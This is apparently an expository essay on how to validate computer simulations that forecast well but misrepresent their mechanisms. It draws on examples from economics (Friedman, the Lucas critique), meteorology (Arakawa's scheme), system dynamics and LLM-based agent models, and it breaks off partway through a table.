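# Validating simulations that forecast well but misrepresent their mechanisms

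## What it means to validate a simulation

A computer simulation is a program that imitates a real-world process step by step, usually so that people can study or forecast the process without waiting for it or interfering with it. Scientists first used simulations in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and now use them in fields from particle physics to economics and epidemiology. Anyone who acts on a simulation's results needs some reason to trust them, and validation is the search for that reason.

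A simulation can forecast well while misrepresenting how the system it imitates works. Whether such a simulation deserves trust depends on what validation is supposed to establish, and modellers have never agreed on this. In *Validity is a matter of confidence*, Lane (2015) reviewed several decades of the literature and found no standard terminology. He cites two researchers who had counted more than 300 tests of validity by 1984. The terms therefore need to be defined first.

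### Models, simulations and targets

A model is a simplified description, in equations, rules or physical parts, that people use to learn about a real system or process, called the target. A simulation runs a model through time. *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation* (Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich, 2010) quotes the philosopher Stephan Hartmann's definition, that a simulation "imitates one process by another process". One of the paper's examples is a study of how smallpox might spread through Portland, Oregon. The underlying model was a static description of the city, with about 181,000 locations and the times each inhabitant entered and left every place they visited during the day. The simulation began when the researchers added infected people to the model and had the computer calculate how the disease would spread.

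A mechanism is the parts of a system and the causal relations among them that produce its behaviour. The target has one and so does the model, and the two can differ. Troitzsch, in *Validating Simulation Models*, gives a case worth following in detail. In the 1950s and 1960s the roughly 150 grammar schools of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate had teaching staffs that were either heavily male or heavily female; almost none had between 40 and 60 per cent women. By the early 1970s the staffs were mixed. A simulation reproduces this history from three assumptions:

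- Men and women have the same overall chance of filling a vacancy.
- Men stay in their jobs about twice as long as women.
- The probability that a newly hired woman goes to a given school is proportional to exp(κξ), where ξ is the share of women already teaching there and κ is a fixed number.

The simulated schools mix much as the real ones did when κ is 0.5, but they would have stayed segregated, and increasingly so, if κ were above 1.

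The staffs of the real schools became mixed for another reason, which the simulation cannot represent because it includes no pupils. Most small towns could not afford separate grammar schools for boys and girls, so as more girls enrolled, the schools began to teach both, and their staffs then became mixed too.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Modellers do three jobs that outsiders easily confuse. The first is verification, which means checking that the computer program does what the model's equations or rules say. For the school simulation, this would include checking that the program gives men and women equal odds. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) reduces verification to whether the programmer implemented the model correctly and how large the numerical error is. Numerical error arises because a computer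 advances in finite steps, while many equations describe smooth change. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a common check is to make the steps smaller and see whether the output settles on a stable answer.

Calibration means setting a model's adjustable numbers so that its output matches known data. A modeller could calibrate the school simulation by trying values of κ until the simulated staffs mixed on the right date. That match would not be evidence for the model, because the modeller chose κ to produce it.

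Validating a model means gathering evidence on whether people can rely on it for what they use it for. David, Fachada and Rosa argue in *Verifying and Validating Simulations* that neither verification nor validation can be considered apart from the simulation's purpose, an idea philosophers have developed as "adequacy for purpose". Pathmanathan instead asks whether the model accurately represents the real world, though he too ties a model's credibility to a "context of use". Lane's history suggests that this tension between representation and usefulness is old. Early writers in operational research, the mathematical study of how organisations should run things, took validation to mean showing that a model represents its target, and usefulness became prominent only over the following decades.

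Older authors sometimes swap "verify" and "validate". Lane points out that an influential 1967 paper by Naylor and Finger used "verify" throughout for what most people now call validation. "Validated" also sounds like "proven", when a validated model is at best one with good evidence behind it. Naomi Oreskes and her co-authors objected to the term for this reason in 1994, arguing that validity belongs to logical arguments and that applying the term to simulations invites overconfidence.

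The jobs also overlap more than the definitions suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that modellers often pick equations as a compromise between what best describes the target and what a computer can handle, and sometimes pick them to cancel out errors that the stepwise calculation introduces. If the simulation then forecasts well, its success is due to the equations and the method of calculation together, so it is hard to say that anyone has validated the equations themselves.

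### Zeigler's three kinds of validity

In his 1976 textbook *Theory of Modelling and Simulation*, the systems theorist Bernard Zeigler distinguished three kinds of validity, which modellers often treat as successive levels.

A model has replicative validity if it reproduces data already collected from the target. It has predictive validity if it matches data that nobody used to build or calibrate it. Zeigler's own definition, as Troitzsch gives it, is stricter and requires the model's output to come before the data. A model has structural validity if it produces the behaviour in the same way as the target. *Validation of Simulation* (Küppers and Lenhard, 2005) quotes Zeigler's description of such a model as one that "truly reflects the way in which the real system operates to produce this behaviour".

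The school simulation has replicative validity, at least for the broad shape of the record. Its predictive validity is unknown. Troitzsch remarks that somebody could in principle have written the three assumptions in 1950, but the modellers wrote them with forty years of data in hand. The simulation lacks structural validity, and Troitzsch calls it a poor explanation.

The ladder image is a little misleading because it implies that models achieve the three kinds of validity in order. Troitzsch notes that early social simulations often aimed for structural validity first and paid little attention to the other two, since there was hardly any data to match. Küppers and Lenhard reject the ranking as a standard for judging social simulations, because the goal there is often to find some set of rules that would generate a familiar pattern. Their objection to the ranking is fair, but the three properties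 are still distinct.

Structural validity is by far the hardest of the three to test. Zeigler (1976), in *The Hierarchy of System Specifications and the Problem of Structural Inference*, explained why: a test compares the model's behaviour with the target's behaviour, so it cannot directly validate a claim about how the target works inside. He then wondered whether even an infinite amount of such data could establish that a model has the right mechanism. Martens and Put (1999), in *A Theory of Structural Model Validity in Simulation*, argue that the inference runs one way only. The right structure guarantees the right behaviour, and the right behaviour does not guarantee the right structure. (Even the first half needs a model that is right throughout. One with the right parts and badly measured quantities can forecast poorly.)

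In a variation on one of their examples, a machine processes one item a minute, and items arrive every half minute. Whenever more than five items are waiting, the machine works four times as fast until the queue is empty. So the queue grows by one a minute for about six minutes, shrinks by two a minute for about three, and starts again. Suppose a modeller writes a program in which the machine runs on a clock, slow for six minutes and fast for three, however many items are waiting. The program's queue would rise and fall just as the real one does, indefinitely. Modellers call this equifinality, which means that several structures or settings fit the available data about equally well. More data of the same kind would not help the modeller discover that the program has the wrong mechanism, but opening up the machine or interfering with it would.

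### Predicting what an intervention will do

If the factory's manager raises the arrival rate to three items a minute, the real queue grows by two a minute, passes five after about three minutes, and triggers the fast speed, which drains it in about six more. The clock program matched the record perfectly, but it now wrongly predicts that the queue will grow without limit, by nine items every cycle, because it gains twelve during the slow phase and loses only three during the fast one.

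The clock program lacks accuracy under intervention, which is the ability to predict correctly what happens when someone deliberately changes the system being simulated. The school simulation probably lacks it too. Troitzsch's account implies that the staffs would have stayed divided for longer if the state had paid small towns to keep separate schools for girls and boys. The simulation would still have shown them mixing on the same schedule.

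The standard illustration is a barometer. A drop in air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so the needle forecasts storms, but pushing it down with a finger doesn't change the weather. Woodward (2007) discusses this example while presenting an account of causation in which, roughly, X causes Y when an ideal manipulation of X alone would leave the two correlated. By that test, air pressure, not the needle, causes storms. The rule "when the needle drops, expect a storm" still has predictive validity, which is enough for someone deciding whether to bring in the washing. It fails only when someone relies on it to prevent storms by holding the needle up.

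A model can be accurate under intervention without being structurally valid, because it can get the responses right without copying the mechanism. The manager could try a dozen arrival rates, write down the longest queue that each produced, and use the list as a model. For those rates, and probably for rates in between, the list would correctly give the effect of changing the rate, even though it doesn't represent the machine, the queue or any rule connecting them. But it couldn't predict the effect of changes far beyond those already tried, such as buying a second machine.

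### How to score a forecast

Predictive validity comes in degrees, and forecasters measure it by testing a model on held-out data, which they set aside before fitting the model. They do this because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any data it was fitted to, including chance features of that data. When the target changes slowly or occurs rarely, modellers often use a backtest, in which the model forecasts a past period using only data available before it. A backtest is a weaker test than a forecast of the real future because the person who chose the model's rules usually knows what happened, even if the model was never fitted to the later data.

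An error on held-out data means little by itself. Missing tomorrow's temperature by two degrees is poor work in a place where the temperature hardly changes and good work where it swings by twenty. So forecasters compare the model with a baseline, some simple rule that anyone could apply, such as "tomorrow will be like today" or "expect the long-run average". The comparison gives a number called skill:

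skill = 1 − (model error ÷ baseline error)

Suppose a program forecasts the next day's top wind speed and misses by 4 km/h on average over a held-out month, while a baseline rule, "tomorrow will be like today", misses by 5 km/h over the same days. The program's skill is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2, which means its average error is a fifth smaller than the baseline's. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast as accurate as the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill.

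The skill score depends on the baseline and the measure of error, so readers should check both. Against a better baseline with an error of 4, the same program would have a skill of 0, and against a worse one with an error of 8, it would have a skill of 0.5. If the original 4 and 5 were root-mean-square errors, squaring them before applying the formula would raise the skill from 0.2 to 1 − 16/25, or 0.36, with no change in the forecasts. A month is also a short trial, so some of the 0.2 may be luck.

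Even so, a graded score such as skill has an advantage over the pass-or-fail statistical tests that modellers often use, because it measures the size of the error. Martens and Put point out that every model contains some error, so any model will fail a test for the absence of error once the sample is large enough, however small the error is.

Skill does not measure how a forecast was produced. A forecaster can earn a positive score by watching a barometer or by solving the equations of the atmosphere.

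### High skill and the wrong mechanism

Rykiel (1996), writing about ecological models, traced much of the confusion over validation to two separate problems: how to certify that a model works well enough for its intended use, and how to test its theoretical content. When the intended use is forecasting, a skill score is direct evidence on the first problem but only indirect evidence on the second. The clock program, for example, would have had a perfect score until the day the manager changed the arrival rate.

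Models of the future of artificial intelligence can also forecast well while misrepresenting their mechanisms. A takeoff model estimates how fast AI capability will grow once AI contributes to AI research. A diffusion model estimates how the share of people or firms using a technology will grow. A deployment model estimates how AI systems will affect output, jobs or other outcomes once people use them. Some users of these models only want to know what is coming, while others want to know what a law, a subsidy or a pause would change. For both groups, and for users of simulations generally, the question is whether a model with high predictive validity and low structural validity can count as validated, and if so, for what.

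## The case for judging a simulation by its forecasts

One answer is that a model that forecasts well needs no other validation, even if it misrepresents the mechanism. The best-known defence of this view comes from economics. By the 1940s economists commonly assumed that firms maximise their expected returns, as though every manager knew the firm's cost and demand curves and solved the equations. When critics asked businessmen how they made decisions, the businessmen did not describe any such calculation. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, replied that their answers were irrelevant. He compared using them to test the theory with testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. He argued that economists should judge the theory by whether it predicts what firms do.

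### Friedman on unrealistic assumptions

Friedman's main example is the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum near the earth's surface, a dropped body falls s = ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32, so it falls 64 feet in the first two seconds. Real bodies fall through air, which at sea level presses on every square inch with a force of about 15 pounds. Friedman argues that nobody can tell from that number alone whether the pressure is close enough to zero for the formula to apply. The formula works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather dropped beside it. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, which stops accelerating well before it lands, even though the air at that height is thinner and so closer to a vacuum. Anyone who judged the formula by how nearly its assumption holds would wrongly expect it to work better for the ball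 dropped from the aeroplane than for the one dropped from the roof.

Critics usually say they want more realism, not perfect realism. Friedman asked how they would choose which details to add. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would include the colour of each trader's eyes. Everyone would leave out eye colour and keep the farmers' costs, because costs affect the market more. But economists learn which details matter by seeing which ones improve the predictions, so the critics end up relying on the test they meant to replace. I think this is his best argument, and it applies to simulations too, since every modeller must decide what to leave out.

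He also explained why a false assumption might keep giving true predictions. Expert billiard players make shots as if they knew the relevant mathematics. They may not know it, but they wouldn't be experts if they couldn't get roughly the same results without it. Similarly, firms that stray far from maximising their returns tend to lose money and close, so the survivors behave like maximisers even if their managers follow habit.

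Simon (1963) attacked this explanation in *Testability and Approximation*. He pointed out that nobody has observed that surviving firms are at their profit-maximising positions, because an outside observer is no better than the firm at working out what those positions are. He also explained the falling ball differently. In his view, an idealised theory works when real conditions are close enough to its assumptions, and its lack of realism is a flaw that scientists tolerate because they can only calculate so much. Friedman's aeroplane example fits this account if we measure how far the real fall departs from a fall in a vacuum by comparing the drag on the body with its weight, which is a better measure than air pressure. Drag is small compared with the weight of the ball dropped from the roof, but it soon matches the weight of the feather and eventually matches the weight of the ball dropped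 from the aeroplane. A physicist who knows this can predict where the formula will fail without testing it.

Summaries of Friedman's position often omit two parts of it. First, he wanted a theory to predict only the class of phenomena it was designed for, and he treated a statement of where the theory works as part of the theory. Second, he wanted economics to predict the consequences of changes in circumstances, such as the effect of a higher cigarette tax on the price of cigarettes, and not just to extend trends. In this report's terms, he was asking for accuracy under intervention as well as predictive validity. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman’s Stance*, even reads him as a causal realist, someone who thinks that good theories identify real causes. The simpler view usually attributed to him, that a forecasting record is enough, needs other support.

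### How Arakawa kept a model atmosphere from blowing up

Küppers and Lenhard find that support in a case from meteorology. The modellers already trusted a theory but, by this account, did better by departing from it.

In 1955 Norman Phillips, a meteorologist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, simulated the circulation of the whole atmosphere. He started from six equations expressing well-known laws of hydrodynamics. So that a computer could solve them, he used stepwise versions that gave the pressure, temperature and wind speed only at the points of a grid. The simulated air settled into patterns much like the real ones, including the belt of westerly winds north of the equator. Most experts had thought the atmosphere far too complicated for such a simple model, and the resemblance impressed them. But after about four weeks of simulated time, the model's energy rose sharply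 and the patterns became chaotic.

Phillips and his colleagues first blamed rounding errors, according to *Arakawa's Computation Device*, a history from the American Institute of Physics. Phillips then traced the problem to the grid. Suppose the grid points are 300 km apart and the simulated air contains a wave 400 km long. Each point is three quarters of a wavelength past the last, so the values at the points are exactly those of a wave 1,200 km long. The computer treats the short wave as the long one, an error called aliasing. This error recurred at every step and fed energy into waves that should not have been there.

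Most modellers tried to smooth the errors away before they could grow. Akio Arakawa, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), instead replaced one operator in the equations, which describes how moving air carries its own spin from place to place. His version held two totals constant: the kinetic energy of the wind and enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the air is spinning. With these totals fixed, the errors could not grow without limit. Many of his colleagues were sceptical because real air loses kinetic energy to friction. Arakawa later summed up their objection as "Why require conservation while nature does not conserve?" He answered that he held enstrophy constant to make the calculation behave more realistically, without claiming that it is constant in nature.

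In an experiment that Küppers and Lenhard date to 1978, the meteorologist Jule Charney compared Arakawa's model of the atmosphere with two others, from groups at Livermore and Princeton, that relied on smoothing. He started all three from the same conditions and ran them for several weeks to see how fast small initial errors would grow. Only Arakawa's model varied irregularly, as real weather does outside the tropics, without settling into a cycle. Researchers therefore used the results from Arakawa's model as their guide to how far ahead anyone could hope to forecast the weather. Other groups borrowed his scheme, including one at NASA under James Hansen. The NASA model's grid was so coarse that barely a dozen cells covered the contiguous United States, but AIP reports that the model still produced a jet stream.

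Küppers and Lenhard conclude that "performance beats theoretical accuracy", and that a simulation can get the behaviour right without getting the structure right. They think this goes beyond Friedman, because the modellers had a highly accurate mathematical description and gave the simulation's behaviour priority over it. In *Tools or Toys?*, Arnold (2010) cites the same case and turns the conclusion into a general rule. If reliable empirical tests of a model are available, they matter more than how well founded its theory and modelling techniques are, and a model that passes them is acceptable even if its assumptions look wrong, though perhaps only as a description of the phenomena.

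### What Arakawa changed

Arakawa's own paper makes his operator look much less like a departure from theory. Arakawa (1966), in *Computational Design for Long-Term Numerical Integration of the Equations of Fluid Motion*, starts from the standard equation for a fluid that flows in two dimensions without friction:

∂ζ/∂t = J(ζ, ψ)

Here ζ is the vorticity, or local spin, of the fluid, and ψ is a function that describes the flow. J, the operator that Arakawa replaced, gives the rate at which the flow changes the vorticity at each point by carrying fluid past it. If no fluid enters or leaves the region, the averages of ζJ and ψJ over the region are exactly zero, so the flow can move kinetic energy and squared vorticity around but cannot create or destroy either. The conservation that Arakawa's colleagues objected to therefore follows from the frictionless equation itself.

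The usual grid version of J breaks this rule. When two neighbouring grid points interact, one might gain three units of squared vorticity while the other loses only two, which adds a false unit to the total. Arakawa argued that false gains tend to outweigh false losses because of the way the flow stretches eddies. His remedy was to average three ordinary grid versions of J with equal weights, which he showed is the only weighting of the three that conserves both energy and squared vorticity.

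Friction is a separate term that a modeller can still add to the equation. Küppers and Lenhard are therefore misleading when they write that Arakawa had to assume that the atmosphere preserves its kinetic energy. He required only that one part of the calculation create no energy, and the corresponding part of the original equation creates none either.

They also say that a simulation like Arakawa's need not solve the basic equations, "not even in the limit" of an ever finer grid. His operator does approach the original one in that limit. For a simple wave carried along by a steady wind, its error as a fraction of the correct value is about

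(kd)²/6

where d is the distance between grid points and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. For a wave 12 grid intervals long, the error is about 4.6 per cent. Halving the grid spacing cuts it to about 1.1 per cent, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

By this measure the usual operator is slightly better, with the same error for waves travelling along the grid lines and half the error for waves travelling diagonally. Arakawa's operator is less accurate for some individual waves but gets the totals right, which mattered more over several weeks. Phillips agreed, writing in a passage that Küppers and Lenhard quote that Arakawa's system "realistically represented" how the flow moves energy and vorticity between waves of different lengths. So Arakawa's scheme was also faithful to the theory, but in a different respect.

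Dubinkina and Frank compared three grid versions from Arakawa's paper: one that conserves energy, one that conserves enstrophy and one that conserves both. In long runs of a simplified model of large-scale flow, the statistics depended greatly on which version they used. According to Arakawa, conserving either quantity is enough to prevent the blow-up, so a modeller who checked only that the simulation kept running could have accepted any of the three.

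Phillips says Arakawa's model stood out in Charney's comparison because its behaviour resembled what meteorologists already knew about the atmosphere. That is evidence of replicative validity, but nobody scored the three models on how well they forecast future weather.

The modellers knew the right equations but could not tell from them which grid version would behave like the atmosphere, and sensible experts rejected the best candidate because its assumptions looked wrong. However, the case doesn't show that a model with the wrong mechanism performed best.

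### Artificial viscosity

Küppers and Lenhard mention a better example of a useful falsehood only in passing. Shock waves, such as the front of an explosion, are abrupt jumps in pressure, far thinner than the spacing of any practical grid. A straightforward simulation of one produces violent oscillations that would not occur in a real gas. To suppress them, the mathematician John von Neumann added an "artificial viscosity", a term that makes the simulated fluid very sticky wherever it compresses sharply. This spreads the jump over several grid cells, and the oscillations die down.

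Real fluids do not have this viscosity, and real shocks are much narrower. But the added term still conserves mass, momentum and energy, so the simulated shock moves at about the right speed and has about the right pressure on either side. An engineer can therefore use the simulation to predict when a blast will reach a wall, but not to study the inside of the shock.

Winsberg calls cases like this "reliability without truth". Modellers trust artificial viscosity because it has worked on a wide range of problems, though none of them believes the fluid contains it. If so, a long record of success is not enough to show that a modelling assumption is true. (Machine-learned weather models, which are trained on past weather data, raise the same issue for a whole model instead of one term.) Arnold agrees that a technique can earn credibility from its past successes, but adds that someone must at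 some point have checked those successes more directly. This is fairly easy for artificial viscosity, since physicists can produce shock waves in a laboratory and measure them.

### When a simple rule matches the structural models

Forecast tests can also count against models whose mechanisms look plausible. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff published a test of several structural models of exchange rates, which derive the price of a currency from causes such as money supplies, incomes and interest rates. Their baseline was a random walk, which amounts to forecasting that the rate will stay where it is today. They refitted the models with each new month of data and forecast the dollar's value against the mark, the yen and the pound up to twelve months ahead. They gave the structural models the actual later values of the money supplies, incomes and interest rates, which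 no real forecaster has, but the random walk still did as well as any of them. Later economists found structural models that beat it, mostly in forecasts several years ahead, but few of those gains held up across currencies and time periods.

A company that has to exchange currency in three months should take this result seriously, because the structural models have little or no skill at forecasting exchange rates. The result is weaker evidence that the models have the wrong mechanism. Charles Engel and Kenneth West argued in 2005 that standard theories of exchange rates imply something close to a random walk if traders give enough weight to the distant future. A central banker also cannot use the random walk to work out what raising interest rates would do, because it does not include interest rates.

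### Looking under the hood

Hausman (1992), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, grants for the sake of argument that economists should care only about predicting the phenomena their theory is for, but argues that Friedman's conclusion still doesn't follow. He compares judging a theory to judging a used car. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, but the state of its engine is still relevant, because a test drive covers only a tiny part of the driving the buyer will do. If she could observe all of that driving in advance, she would have no reason to open the bonnet. She can't, so a mechanic's opinion is worth having, most of all when she plans to use the car in new conditions or when it has already broken down.

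Theories are similar, because people need them most where they don't yet know whether the predictions are right. Hausman accepts that a long record reduces the need for an inspection, and that some faults don't matter, such as a broken air conditioner in Alaska. He adds that economic data are harder to interpret than a test drive, which makes inspection more important in economics.

Friedman could accept most of this. He already allowed that a theory's assumptions can provide indirect evidence, since someone can treat an assumption as a prediction about a different class of phenomena, check it, and weigh the result by how closely the two classes are related. He could add that mechanics learn which faults matter from how cars perform. They warn about worn brakes because cars with worn brakes have failed to stop, and a good mechanic would ignore an odd-looking part that had never affected how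 any car drove. On this view, an inspection is an easy way to forecast a car's performance from that of other cars, and performance is still the standard. Friedman could also point out that inspections go wrong, as when Arakawa's colleagues examined how his model worked and rejected a part that was sound.

I think this reply successfully defends prediction as the goal by giving up the claim that made the essay famous, that checking a theory's assumptions adds nothing to checking its predictions. The reply also helps less when the new use is unlike anything in the record, because the mechanic then has no similar cars to learn from.

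One of Friedman's own examples shows the difficulty with judging a model by its forecasts. He expected that economists could predict roughly how a cigarette tax would affect prices by treating the cigarette companies as if they were in perfect competition, but he noted that the same assumption would have given the wrong answer about price controls in the Second World War. Costs were presumably rising while the legal price stayed fixed, so perfectly competitive firms would have made fewer cigarettes. The real companies made substantially more, apparently because each wanted to protect its brand and market share. Friedman wrote that people would "doubtless" have recognised the problem before the event, but he didn't say how. Accurate predictions about taxes would not have warned them, because they needed to know what the companies were trying to protect, which is knowledge of the mechanism.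 Robert Lucas later made a general criticism of the models that economists used to advise governments, on the related ground that people change their behaviour when policy changes.

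## The case for requiring the right mechanism

The opposite answer is that a model used to choose an action must represent the mechanism correctly, however well it forecasts. The action can change the conditions that made the forecasts accurate, as happened when the factory manager raised the arrival rate. The best-known argument for this view is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976.

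### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, governments used large econometric models, sets of equations fitted to past data on spending, investment, wages and prices, to guide policy. These models forecast the next few quarters well, so economists also used them to simulate untried policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas accepted that the forecasts were good but argued that the simulations "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about what the policies would do. The equations describe people's decisions about how much to spend, invest or produce. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which depend partly on how the government usually behaves. The fitted numbers therefore depend partly on the old policy, and a new policy will change them.

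One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when prices are rising quickly. The version below uses his algebra with invented numbers.

Imagine a country of bakers, each selling bread in a different town. A baker sees the price of bread in her own town at once but learns what happened to prices elsewhere only later. If bread has become dearer in her town alone, it pays to bake more. If all prices have risen together, it doesn't. So when her price rises unexpectedly, she has to guess how much of the surprise is local. Her best guess is the fraction

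τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of local price movements and σ² is the variance of general inflation around its average. If general inflation is steady, she can put most surprises down to local causes.

Suppose she bakes β per cent more for every 1 per cent by which she thinks her price has risen relative to others. Over the whole country the local movements cancel out, which leaves

y = b(x − π), with b = βτ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

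Here y is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend, x is inflation, and π is the average inflation everyone has come to expect. The equation is a straight line, y = a + bx, where a = −bπ.

Let β be 2 and τ² be 3. Under the old policy, inflation averages 2 per cent with a variance of 1, so b is 2 × 3/4, or 1.5, and the line is y = −3 + 1.5x. An economist who knew nothing about the bakers' guesses could find this line in the data and use it to forecast output perfectly from the inflation rate for as long as the policy lasted. For example, inflation of 3 per cent would always come with output 1.5 per cent above trend.

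The government now notices that 5 per cent inflation comes with output 4.5 per cent above trend on this line. It adopts a policy that produces 5 per cent inflation on average, with larger swings from year to year.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average inflation, π | 2 | 5 |
| Variance of inflation, σ² | 1 | 9 |
| Bakers' response, β | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of local prices, τ² | 3 | 3 |
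| Slope, b | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Intercept, a | −3 | −2.5 |

Once the bakers have learned the new policy, 5 per cent inflation surprises nobody, and in an average year output is exactly on trend, 4.5 points below the old line. The old line also overstates the effect of departures from the average, because an extra point of inflation now raises output by only half a point. The bakers' response, the variance of local prices and how the bakers make their guesses have not changed. An economist who knew those three things could have worked out the new line before the policy began.

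The old line would not fail immediately. As long as the bakers still expected 2 per cent inflation, 5 per cent would raise output just as the line predicts. Lucas thought that something similar had recently happened, since fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way but not the worse trade-off that followed. Other policies can make an equation fail at once. People who know that a tax surcharge is temporary will cut their spending only a little, so an equation fitted to more lasting changes in income will exaggerate its effect from the start. (This example rests on Friedman's own theory of consumption, and Lucas said that little in his critique was not already implicit in the work of Friedman and two other economists, John Muth and Frank Knight.)

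Forecasters could refit the line under the new policy, and it would again be perfect. Lucas observed that they routinely made repairs like this. They re-estimated equations, ignored data from before 1947, and shifted an equation's intercept whenever its recent errors ran in one direction. He didn't blame them, because the repairs improved the forecasts. But the equations and the repairs together produced the good record, so it was no evidence for the equations when economists held them constant to simulate policies years ahead.

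The resulting errors can be large. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how tax credits affect investment, assuming that firms expected every change to be permanent. Governments often intend such credits to be temporary, so that firms will invest during a slump instead of later. Suppose that a machine costs 100, interest is 14 per cent, and the machine loses 15 per cent of its value each year. Owning it for a year costs 29. A permanent credit of 10 per cent lowers both the purchase price and the resale value by a tenth, so the cost falls to 26.1. If the credit is about to end, the firm pays 90 now and next year has a used machine worth 85, because new ones cost 100 again. Including interest, owning the machine for that year costs 17.6. Lucas calculated that a credit lasting one year on average, with five-year gaps, would increase the capital that firms want by about 4.5 times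 as much as the standard method implied, though he thought a more realistic account of delays would reduce the figure somewhat.

His remedy was to model how people's behaviour depends on the policy rule, and then to compare rules. That works only for rules that the public understands, because nobody can predict how people will interpret a series of unexplained measures and respond to them. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* offers a remedy that takes less work and applies it to two existing models, one of them from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It keeps each model but assumes that people form their expectations rationally, so that their expectations change when the policy does.

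Economists still disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. Many Keynesians accepted its logic but thought that the combination of inflation and unemployment in the 1970s had other causes, such as higher oil prices. Several later studies looked for the shifts in behaviour that Lucas predicted and did not find them. Jesper Lindé argued in 2001 that the usual test would often miss these shifts in the small samples available to economists, so not finding them is only weak evidence that they didn't happen.

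Lucas's argument also requires less than full structural validity. The economist needs to know how the bakers form their guesses, because the new policy affects those guesses, but doesn't need to know how they bake bread.

### Testing structure in system dynamics

System dynamics, a simulation method that the engineer Jay Forrester developed at MIT around 1960, has a stricter standard. Its models consist of quantities that build up or run down, such as a firm's stock of goods, and feedback loops through which these quantities affect their own growth. Each equation is a claim about what causes what. Barlas and Carpenter (1987), in *A Fundamental Philosophy of Science Question and Validation of System Dynamics Models*, therefore require both that the modeller justify every equation and that the output match the data. They require only the match with data from a purely statistical model, because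 it makes no causal claims.

Forrester and Peter Senge published the standard set of tests in 1980. There were 17, according to *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*. Eckerd, Landsbergen and Desai, in *The Validity Tests Used by Social Scientists and Decision Makers*, sort them into tests of a model's structure, its behaviour and its implications for policy. Barlas (1994), in *Model Validation in System Dynamics*, gives an order for carrying out many of them. Modellers should first examine the equations without running the model, then run it under conditions that might expose a faulty structure, and only then compare its ordinary output with data. Four of these tests are useful to try on the clock program, which matched the factory's record by switching the machine between slow and fast on a schedule.

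Comparing each equation with what is known about the target immediately shows that the program has the wrong mechanism. One equation makes the machine's speed depend on the time, and anyone who has seen the machine speed up when more than five items are waiting can reject that equation. But this test requires someone to have that knowledge, and it can't reveal what a modeller has left out. Every assumption in the school simulation could agree with the staff records even though the simulation leaves out pupils. Barlas lists a separate test, boundary adequacy, for such omissions.

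Checking units means confirming that both sides of an equation have the same units. A modeller who set the machine's speed equal to the number of items waiting would be equating items per minute with items. She could make the units match by multiplying by a constant of "one per minute", but Barlas forbids such constants unless they correspond to something real. The test is good at finding careless mistakes and forgotten time delays. It can't detect a false equation whose units match, so the clock program would pass.

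Modellers test extreme inputs because, as Barlas points out, people often know what would happen then even when they can't predict an ordinary day. If no items arrive, the queue must empty and stay empty. The test would catch a program that kept subtracting one item a minute, because its queue would soon become negative. The clock program could pass, because its queue empties with no arrivals and grows enormously with a hundred a minute, as the real one would. It goes wrong at three arrivals a minute, which is not an extreme input. The test can also be too severe. Friedman's formula for falling bodies is good enough for a ball dropped from a roof, but it fails for one dropped from an aeroplane, and Eckerd and colleagues write that a model that fails at extremes has an inadequate structure.

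The last test is to remove a feedback loop. In the factory, the length of the queue affects the machine's speed, which in turn affects the length of the queue. If the manager disconnects the device that counts the items, the machine stays slow and the queue grows by one item a minute without end. The clock program has no such loop, so its queue keeps rising and falling, which shows that the program has the wrong mechanism. Barlas calls this kind of test modified-behaviour prediction. It is the most informative of the four tests because it changes the target itself, but modellers often can't carry it out for the same reason. A central bank, for example, can't switch off people's expectations to see what happens to prices. Without data from an altered target, a modeller can only remove the loop from the model and ask experts whether the result looks right. Even when a model passes against such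 data, the test gives little evidence about the loops that nobody removed.

Barlas compares a model's ordinary output with data last, and he cares more about broad patterns, such as the length and size of a cycle, than about exact values. If a model fails at this stage, he advises changing its parameters, not its structure, because the earlier tests have already established confidence in the structure. This advice is risky because a wrong structure can pass the earlier tests, and a modeller who then adjusts the parameters until the output fits hides the best remaining evidence that the structure is wrong.

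### When the agents are language models

Equations are much harder to check if nobody wrote them. An agent-based model simulates many individuals, or agents, whose interactions produce a larger pattern. Modellers traditionally write the agents' rules themselves, such as "buy if the price falls below 10". Since about 2023, many have instead used large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text. The modeller describes a character and a situation, and the language model writes what the character does. The mechanism that produces the behaviour is then somewhere among billions of learned numbers that nobody knows how to interpret reliably.

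*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) proposes a scale for judging how far a simulation goes towards explaining its target, and illustrates it with an imaginary social network whose users become polarised.

| Level | What the modeller adds | In the social network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post and reply while researchers watch |
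| 1 | A precisely defined pattern to reproduce | The sentiment scores of posts split into clusters over time |
| 2 | A hypothesis about the cause, and a statement of what each part of the simulation stands for | Users respond to posts they agree with, and the feed promotes posts that get responses |
| 3 | Evidence for or against the hypothesis | Surveys supply the agents' starting opinions, and polarisation falls when researchers weaken the promotion |

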